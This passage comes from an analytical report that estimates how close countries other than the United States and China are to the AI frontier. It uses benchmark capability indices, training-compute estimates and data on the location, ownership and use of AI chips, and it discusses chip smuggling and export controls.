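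One reason is that Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, since results near zero or 100% are weak evidence of a model's capability. The August data include Cohere's Command A (March 2025) and an August 2025 version of Mistral Medium, both without a score.

Epoch AI also tends to test frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier", as a staff member explained in a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It is unlikely to have overlooked a model close to the frontier, because such a model would attract attention and many testers, but a model 12 to 18 months behind is much easier to miss. The finding that no outside model meets the six-month cutoff is therefore fairly safe. The finding that none meets the 12-month cutoff is less safe, and "one model within 18 months" is better read as "at least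 one".

### Other rankings

Artificial Analysis's October 2026 ranking, as reported in Chen's Caixin column, had two models from outside the United States and China in its top 27. In the September ECI data, the top 27 are all American or Chinese, and 85 models score higher than Mistral Medium 3.5. The two rankings use different tests and cover different models, so one can easily include a developer that the other has never scored. Third countries have few or no models near the top of either ranking, but the Artificial Analysis list suggests that the ECI's count of zero in the top 27 is too low.

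On human-preference leaderboards, people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and their votes determine ratings like those of chess players. Epoch AI leaves these ratings out of the ECI because its formula needs scores between zero and one. The ratings are therefore a largely separate source of evidence, but they predict only how often people will prefer one model's answers to another's. A model can do well by writing clearly and pleasantly, especially on everyday questions that most models answer correctly, and still fail at difficult programming or science. For an agreement meant to limit dangerous abilities, a high rank would justify testing a model further but would not prove that it was near the frontier.

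One scale may also not be enough. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits a version of the index with four separate abilities, partly because earlier work by Epoch AI found that benchmark scores reflect more than one kind of skill. A developer in a third country could be close to the frontier in one area, such as programming, and far behind in the rest, and its single ECI score would not show this. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

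### Test preparation, secret models and language

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's capability when its developer trains it on the test questions, either deliberately or because the questions were in text collected from the internet. Developers can also tune their models for popular tests and publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it acknowledges that optimizing for benchmarks may still inflate scores.

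It is hard to tell which way this biases the comparison between countries, since developers everywhere have a reason to look good. Smaller developers may benefit more, because outsiders test their models less often and more of their score may come from their own reports. If so, third countries lag further behind than the table shows.

Leaving unreleased models out of the frontier has a clearer effect. Epoch AI's August data list one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, without a score. If American companies held their models for four months before release and Mistral AI released its own immediately, Mistral Medium 3.5 would really be 20 months behind. A developer in a third country could also keep a strong model secret, but that model would change the result only if it scored at least ten points higher than any that third countries have released.

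Benchmark scores may understate how useful outside models are to their users, because most widely used benchmarks are in English and many third-country developers build models mainly for Korean, Japanese, Arabic or Indian languages. A model could be the best available for Korean legal documents, and its scores would not show it. This matters for judging how useful these models are in their home countries. It matters less for a US–China agreement, because limits on advanced AI would most likely target skill at programming, mathematics and science, which carries over from one language to another.

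## Estimates of training compute

Countries other than the United States and China have a smaller share of training compute than of the models on Stanford HAI's list of notable models. None of the 2025 models that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train came from these countries. Adding their largest training runs below that threshold brings their share for the year to only about 1%, compared with about 14% in 2024. Both figures are rough because the leading laboratories rarely disclose how much compute they use.

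### Two ways to estimate a training run

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

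The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. Mistral Large 4, announced in October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Using the total parameter count would overestimate its training compute about twentyfold.

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips, the training time, each chip's rated speed and utilization (the fraction of that speed achieved). According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, large runs typically achieve 30–50% utilization. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because few developers report utilization.

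The two methods can be compared on the Swiss model Apertus. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹², or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) gives the developers' own count as 6.74 × 10²⁴. Training took about 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia GH200s, which have roughly the same rated speed as an H100. At full speed the chips would have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the usual range of utilization gives 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developers' count implies a utilization of about 32%, near the bottom of that range.

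Utilization can also be well below the usual range. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a measured average of 21% for an Italian model and a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. An outsider who assumed 40% would have estimated about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the main stage alone and wrongly put the model on lists of models above 10²³. When Epoch AI studied trends in training compute, only 22 models in its data had a utilization estimate.

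When a developer discloses neither the model's details nor the hardware, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI reports that when it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high.

Epoch AI labels each estimate by how far off it might be. It is 90% sure that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

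### Models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably reached it. The table counts these models by country, treating Google DeepMind as American. It also includes the models above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's August 2026 data.

| Threshold | United States | China | Elsewhere | Outside share |
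|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (mid-2025) | 26 | 4 | 3 | 9% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (August 2026) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Six of the 26 American models came from Google DeepMind. Counting them as British would raise the outside share at 10²⁵ FLOP to 27%. At the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI found in 2024 that over half of known models were American and a quarter were Chinese, which leaves somewhat less than a quarter for everyone else. The outside share therefore shrinks as the threshold rises.

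The United States passed 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 with GPT-4, China in January 2024 with Zhipu AI's GLM-4, and France a month later with Mistral Large. The three models above 10²⁶ FLOP are xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both from February 2025, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. GPT-4.5 was at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the mid-2025 list, but Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 3.8 × 10²⁶. That list also included a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which has no estimate in the later data.

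The evidence for the three outside models is thin, as the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, a table that Epoch AI published in 2025, make clear:

| Model | Country | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | France | 26 Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Reported cost and the price of renting H100s |
| Aramco Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | 4 Mar 2024 | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Reported parameters and "data points" |
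| Mistral Large 2 | France | 24 Jul 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely hardware, growth since Mistral Large, and a benchmark score |

The estimate for Mistral Large assumes that Mistral AI spent €20 million, but the source report gave the figure as less than €20 million. If the company spent less than about €17.8 million, the model falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Aramco estimate treats seven trillion "data points" as seven trillion tokens, and the model would fall below the threshold if the true number were 5% lower. All three estimates are labeled "likely", so any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten. Some models above the threshold may also have been left out, as Epoch AI named another 22 from various countries that might exceed it.

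Mistral Large 4 probably also belongs on the list. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral AI trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. Each chip is rated at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 30–50% utilization gives 1.6 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

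The other method, based on parameter and token counts, suggests that range is high. With 49 billion active parameters, the model would need more than 50 trillion training tokens to reach 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over three times as many as Apertus used. Its training compute would still pass 10²⁵ FLOP with 34 trillion tokens or, in the hardware-based estimate, with 19% utilization. The total is almost certainly below 10²⁶ FLOP. Even training at 8-bit precision, which doubles the hardware's rated speed, would give only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilization.

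Training compute is harder to estimate for its predecessor, Mistral Large 3. Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. At 40% utilization, that many H200s would need 97 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The outside share of summed compute

Adding up the training compute of all models, unlike counting the models, gives large runs more weight than small ones. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the writer Dror Poleg adds up the compute of Epoch AI's notable models and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. If a model belongs to two countries, he assigns half of its compute to each.

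The table below gives approximate yearly figures for models with a training compute estimate above 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Compute-intensive models*, and those for 2025 come from the August 2026 data. Compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Year of publication | United States | China | Elsewhere | Outside share | Share if Google DeepMind is half British |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
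| 2023 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 24% |
| 2024 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 14% | 16% |
| 2025 | 132.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0% | No Google estimate |

Leaving out smaller runs changes the result only slightly. For 2024, adding the eight American and Chinese base models between 6.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the outside share from 14% to 11%. For 2025, adding Apertus and Mistral Large 3, with a guess of 10²⁵ FLOP for the latter, raises the share from zero to about 1%.

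The share of notable models from outside the United States and China fell from 30% to 11% between 2023 and 2024, but their share of training compute rose. Third countries produced many notable models in 2023, but they were small. They produced fewer in 2024, but two were large models from Mistral AI. Mistral AI also came closer to the frontier in capability in 2024 than in any other year.

One very large training run can change a year's total enough to shift the outside share. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. If it had come out seven weeks earlier, its compute (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by the 2025 estimate) would have counted toward 2024, and the outside share for that year would have been 5% instead of 14%, even with no change in training in France or Saudi Arabia. Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 make up more than 90% of the 2025 total.

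This concentration is normal. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that in a typical year only about three notable models used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest one. Shares of a year's total compute therefore depend mostly on those few models, so a difference of a few percentage points between years means little.

Models built on other models can also distort the sum. *Compute-intensive models* lists AI Singapore's SEA-LION V3 at 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Meta did 99% of that training when it made Llama 3.1, the model AI Singapore started from. Crediting the full amount to Singapore would overstate the country's contribution a hundredfold and count Meta's training run twice.

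### Compute and capability part ways

More compute generally makes a model better if the methods stay the same, but methods improve quickly. The table compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with its capability scores, both from August 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 (update) | Nov 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 128.7 |
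| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 21 points higher than Mistral Large 2 with less than half the compute. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence because the estimate for Mistral Large 2 relies partly on a benchmark score, and Epoch AI advises against using such estimates to study how compute relates to performance.

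The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5 is firmer evidence. DeepSeek-R1's estimate is rated "confident", so the true figure is probably no more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5's is rated "likely", and the bottom of its range is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at those extremes, DeepSeek-R1 used less than a third of GPT-4.5's compute and had a higher central score.

Better data can also replace compute. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers removed duplicate and low-quality text from its training data and chose the rest carefully.

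This is a problem for any rule that sets a fixed FLOP threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2, which are weak by current standards, but miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 3%, which is far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Lowering the threshold as methods improve would help, but it would bring in many more models each year.

Third countries can have a serious capability with a small share of compute. At 30% utilization, the 4,000 chips that trained Mistral Large 4 would take about five weeks to perform as many operations as training DeepSeek-V4-Pro required. Mistral AI would still need DeepSeek's methods and data, or equally good ones, to get the same result.

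Applying a compute threshold also requires knowing how much compute developers used. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea would apply safety duties to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that no model had reached that level. Epoch AI now estimates that three American models had reached it by then.

### What missing disclosure does to the share

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameters, training data or training time of several of their largest models. It concludes that recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute cannot be fully substantiated. Even for 2023, Epoch AI knew the compute of only 44 of 70 notable base models.

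In the August 2026 data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 have compute estimates, but GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not. Adding up the 2026 column would therefore count some of the Chinese compute but miss the largest American runs.

Missing estimates for American runs make the world total too small and the outside share too large. Suppose outside developers used 2 of the 200 units of compute used worldwide, and estimates cover only 100 units, including those 2. The calculated outside share would be 2% instead of 1%.

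Some outside runs, such as Mistral Medium 3, also lack estimates, which biases the share in the opposite direction. But the undisclosed American runs are probably much larger, so the outside share of all compute is more likely to be below the calculated figure than above it. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that Chinese models have historically been less likely to count as notable, which further inflates the outside share in sums of notable models such as Poleg's.

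### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, the long stage of predicting text, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The standard formula of six operations per parameter per token doesn't work well here, because generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter and the developer may discard most of what the model generates. To estimate the total, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer used for training.

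The hardware method also becomes less reliable, because chip utilization is usually lower during text generation than during training. Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate compute for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they reason before answering.

According to DataHub's *All AI Models*, Epoch AI's database lists post-training compute in a separate column, so a sum of the main column may leave some of it out. Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that of the two DeepSeek-R1 versions built on it at 3.5 and 4.0 × 10²⁴, which suggests that later training added about 6% in January 2025 and about 20% by May. If American laboratories now use even more compute for reinforcement learning, estimates that cover only pretraining understate the American share most.

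Developers outside the United States and China also keep training their models after the main run. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral AI improved the model's coding and cyber defense scores with three more weeks of training before releasing the weights. If Mistral used all 4,000 chips, this added about a third to the compute used in the original two months.

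These figures understate the computing time a developer needs, because they exclude the experiments and failed attempts that precede a successful run. The logged training runs for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an update of the Swiss model, used about 2 million chip-hours of the project's allocation of 9 million, not counting idle time. The rest covered other training stages, tests and experiments.

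## Records of where AI chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Countries other than the United States and China host 18% of the AI computing capacity acquired worldwide since 2022, but their companies probably own a much smaller share. How much capacity their developers use is largely unknown. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets on where chips go, who owns them and who uses them.

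### Where the chips go

According to the Taiwanese news site Yam News, factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining each chip to its memory and connections. Most chips therefore cross a border and leave a customs record on their way to a buyer. Chips that Chinese companies make for their home market leave no such record, and Epoch AI adds those from production data.

To work out how many chips end up in a country, an analyst has to add its imports and production, then subtract its exports. Most of the difficulty comes from subtracting exports. If a distributor imports 1,000 chips into Singapore and sends 900 of them to Malaysia, the two countries' imports total 1,900 chips, although only 1,000 exist.

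The usual trade codes are also far too broad to track AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a page from a trade-data site, uses the code for all processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips. By that measure, world imports were $304 billion in 2023, and five countries took 60.5% of them. The code also includes chips used in phones and cars, so a high rank on that list is weak evidence of AI capacity.

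In Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, China has about 10% of the computing capacity but 18% of the chips, according to Yam News. Its average chip is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere, which Yam News attributes to export controls and China's reliance on slower chips.

The American share has been rising. It is 72% for the whole period since 2022 but was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News. Epoch AI's own summary gives only the total since 2022, so the 78% figure comes from one news report.

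If the report is right, the American share before 2026 must have been lower than 72%. Cumulative chip sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate buyers acquired roughly 13 million more in the first half of 2026, or 40% of the new total. The American share of the earlier 60% then works out at about 68%:

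0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 78% = 72%

The share going to all other countries, including China, therefore fell from about 32% before 2026 to 22%. It is hard to tell how much of that fall was China's. If China took a steady 10%, the share outside the United States and China dropped from 22% to 12%. If China's share fell from 14% to 4%, the outside share stayed at 18%. Something close to this second case is possible, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The outside share would have risen only if China's had fallen from 14% to below 4%.

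These numbers are rough. Yam News also mentions an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of "frontier" AI capacity at the end of 2025, compared with the 68% above. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the seven-point gap gives a fair idea of how uncertain any yearly figure is.

### Which other countries have them

Epoch AI's summary doesn't divide the 18% among countries, but national trade figures give some idea of who has been buying. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

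March 2025 may not have been a typical month, because buyers were hurrying to get ahead of a new American export rule. Some of the machines may also have gone on to China, so the figures show that a great deal of hardware reached Malaysia but not how much of it stayed there.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in late 2026, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. The stockpile equals 600,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 1% of the world total if sales have kept growing at recent rates. It counts toward the share outside the United States and China only if Hong Kong is treated as outside China, and it adds no usable computing power until the chips are installed.

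### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates chip ownership from sales, not customs records (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). It starts with the total number of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centers.

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. The five American hyperscalers together had 71%. Chinese companies had just over 5%, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

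Subtracting both from 100% leaves about 24%. This remainder overstates the share held by companies from other countries because it also contains every American owner outside the big five, including xAI, whose two Colossus data centers in Memphis held around 550,000 H100-equivalents. It probably also contains most of the chips smuggled into China, since Epoch AI leaves those out of its Chinese total and the first buyer on record was usually a company outside China. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025.

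| | Share of world capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| All owners (about 20 million H100-equivalents) | 100% |
| Less five American hyperscalers | −71% |
| Less Chinese companies | −5% |
| Less xAI | −3% |
| Less chips smuggled to China | −3% |
| Everyone else | 18% |

Even this 18% overstates what third-country companies own. It still includes American cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, as well as American universities, government agencies and thousands of ordinary businesses. The smuggling estimate is also very uncertain, and its 90% range would put the last line of the table between 13% and 20%.

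It is unclear whether third-country companies' share has fallen. The share held by all owners other than the five hyperscalers fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies account for some of that decline. If Chinese companies owned 13% in early 2024, the remaining owners held 24% at both dates. If Chinese companies owned less than that, the remaining owners' share has shrunk.

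In absolute terms, owners outside the big five have far more AI chips than before. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million. Even if owners outside the big five still had 37% of the stock at the start of that year, their holdings would have grown from 2.5 million to 5.8 million.

The five hyperscalers and xAI owned about 74% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, while about 68% was in the United States by the rough calculation above. If both figures are right, American companies have at least 6% of the world's capacity in other countries, which would be between a quarter and a third of all capacity outside the United States and China. The true amount is higher if foreign companies own chips in the United States or if CoreWeave and other American firms own chips abroad. But the two datasets use different methods, and errors in either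 could account for much of the six-point gap.

The unit also adds some error, because Epoch AI converts every chip at its highest rated 8-bit speed. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power by rated speed, but perhaps not in practice. If Huawei's chips do less useful work than expected from their ratings, Chinese companies' effective share is below 5%, and everyone else's is slightly higher.

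### Who runs work on them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run, so they barely appear in a table of chip owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column compares each estimate with the total in operation worldwide, which is about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming chips take three months to install after they are sold.

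| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of chips in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together the five developers were using about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. That percentage depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation, and the five developers' share was about half.

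The use rule assigns computing to the developer's country, so a question that someone in Brazil asks ChatGPT counts as American use. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve customers and the other half for research, including training.

The other 60% or so is not a useful upper bound for third countries. Much of it is used to select posts and advertisements on American social networks, and much of the rest serves business customers of American clouds. Smaller developers, Chinese companies and users of open-weight models also account for some of it, but Epoch AI has not tried to estimate each group's share.

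The few known figures for developers in third countries are much smaller. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, or one-sixtieth of what SpaceXAI was using. A hundred clusters of that size would make up only 6% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025.

If Google DeepMind counts as British, another 10% of the chips in operation are used by a company from outside the United States and China, although Google still owns them.

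Shares by use can change quickly because a lease can move capacity from one developer to another without anyone selling or shipping a chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX. Both companies are American, so the national shares stayed the same. A French or Korean developer with a lease of that size would have had thirty times as much computing power as Mistral AI used to train Large 4.

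### Chinese companies that rent abroad

Chinese developers can use advanced chips without bringing them into China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) took the story from the Wall Street Journal and added that Malaysia's government was checking such reports. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the engineers rented the servers.

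For most of the period since 2023, this kind of rental was generally legal. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that American export controls permitted it, subject to limits on its purpose and checks against sanctions lists. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued rules on remote access to advanced chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that the rules require licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Licensing new shipments does not by itself restrict chips already in those countries.

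Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese ownership and smuggling both exclude chips rented overseas. Chinese companies therefore use more than the 5% they own plus the smuggled chips, by an unknown amount. Every chip they rent in a third country counts toward the share outside the United States and China by location but not by use.

### One company's chips under the three rules

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, shows how far the three rules can diverge. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (chips such as the H100), according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though this allegation is unproven.

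| Rule | 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia cataloged | 50,000 GPUs that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Malaysia in import records, but possibly China |
| Ownership | Singapore, unless the real owner is Chinese | Singapore on paper, but possibly Chinese buyers |
| Use | The home countries of the companies that rent them | Possibly China |

Megaspeed's ownership is less certain than Microsoft's or Google's. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, lists Megaspeed among its examples of opaque corporate ownership, and Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's chief executive is under scrutiny for close ties to China. If the company has a Chinese owner, all 136,000 of its GPUs would no longer count toward the share owned outside the United States and China, though their location would be unchanged.

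Megaspeed's imports would equal 136,000 H100-equivalents if each GPU were only as fast as an H100, or about 300,000 if they all matched the newer mix that Epoch AI assumes for the missing chips. Capacity outside the United States and China was roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (18% of 20 million), so Megaspeed's chips alone could make up 4–8% of it.

Suppose a Chinese developer rents the 86,000 GPUs in Malaysia. China could forbid the developer to train a model there, Malaysia could close the site, and the United States could refuse to let Nvidia send replacements. All three governments have some control over the same GPUs, and none of the three rules shows which has the most.

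Assigning AI hardware to countries is difficult in general because a firm's home country can differ from the place where the work happens. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare the two across 137 elements of the AI supply chain. Swiss-based companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but work on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while work in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

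### Records of clusters and data centers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the sites of large groups of AI chips, known as clusters. The United States had about 75% of the recorded computing performance, China 15% and all other countries about 10%.

That is much lower than the 18% from customs records. One likely reason is that a list of clusters picks up large, well-publicized installations, while third countries may have more of their chips in small, unreported ones. Chinese companies also disclose little, so the true total for China is probably higher than the recorded one. In addition, the cluster figures are from April 2025, while the customs figures run into 2026.

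The lower figure may be the better guide to who could train a near-frontier model, because a training run needs thousands of closely connected chips. A country with 50,000 chips spread over 500 sites can't easily use them to train one model. The total number of chips is more relevant to how much AI a country can run for its own people and businesses.

Epoch AI also tracks the largest data centers. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that this dataset had more than 60 sites as of July 2026, three of them Chinese. All the sites together have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, which Liang gives as 27% of the world's deployed total. Some of the sites are still under construction, so part of that capacity may not exist yet. The dataset also omits about three-quarters of the world's computing power, and a country with many medium-sized data centers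 might not appear in it at all.

Counting sites has the same weakness as counting models, because each site counts as one whatever its capacity. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest site in the world.

### Why the United Arab Emirates can appear second

Some rankings of national AI computing capacity put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, ahead of China. A country can rank that high if the compiler counts planned sites as well as working ones.

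Suppose a Gulf state has announced a five-gigawatt campus and has so far switched on 0.2 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, so five gigawatts of similar hardware would be equivalent to about 4.6 million. That is more than four times what all Chinese companies owned at the time, not counting smuggled chips. The 0.2 gigawatts in operation would be equivalent to about 180,000 H100s, or less than 1% of the world total.

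Gaps in the data on China make the comparison even less reliable. A Federal Reserve note (2026) uses Epoch AI's cluster data to chart working and planned clusters separately. It omits China from the planned chart because so little is known about Chinese projects up to 2030, and it treats the figures for working Chinese systems as lower bounds. Adding the two charts together would therefore count the clusters announced in the United Arab Emirates but none of those planned in China.

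Planned sites are evidence of ambition and financing, and some will open. They belong in a forecast that gives a date and allows for delays and cancellations, not in a count of what a country has now.

### Smuggling as a source of error

Smuggling can distort estimates of the outside share because most known routes run through third countries. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then secretly to China is listed as being in Malaysia in the first set of records. If nobody corrects for this, the estimate of the outside share will be too high and the estimate of China's share too low.

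Epoch AI estimated the volume of diverted chips in two ways. The first starts from public allegations of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Megaspeed and employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, make up nearly 90% of that total. Epoch AI then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, though it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

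The second method starts from the Chinese market for banned chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each handles, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. The median estimate was 700,000. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two methods agree, which is some reassurance, but both rely heavily on what journalists have been able to find. The assumption about detection rates comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and AI chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders.

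An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total somewhat lower than Epoch AI did, at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest and fastest chips. They are not independent, because both draw on the same earlier work.

Readers can easily confuse chips with H100-equivalents in these reports. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's count is close to that, at 466,000 physical chips, but it converts them to 663,000 H100-equivalents, a number about 40% higher.

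Trade records provide a separate check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap. A smuggler has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials but has less reason to hide it from Chinese officials, because China doesn't ban the sale of these chips. But countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and the gap alone doesn't show that the servers contained restricted chips.

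The cases investigators have traced are much smaller. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth a total of about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures.

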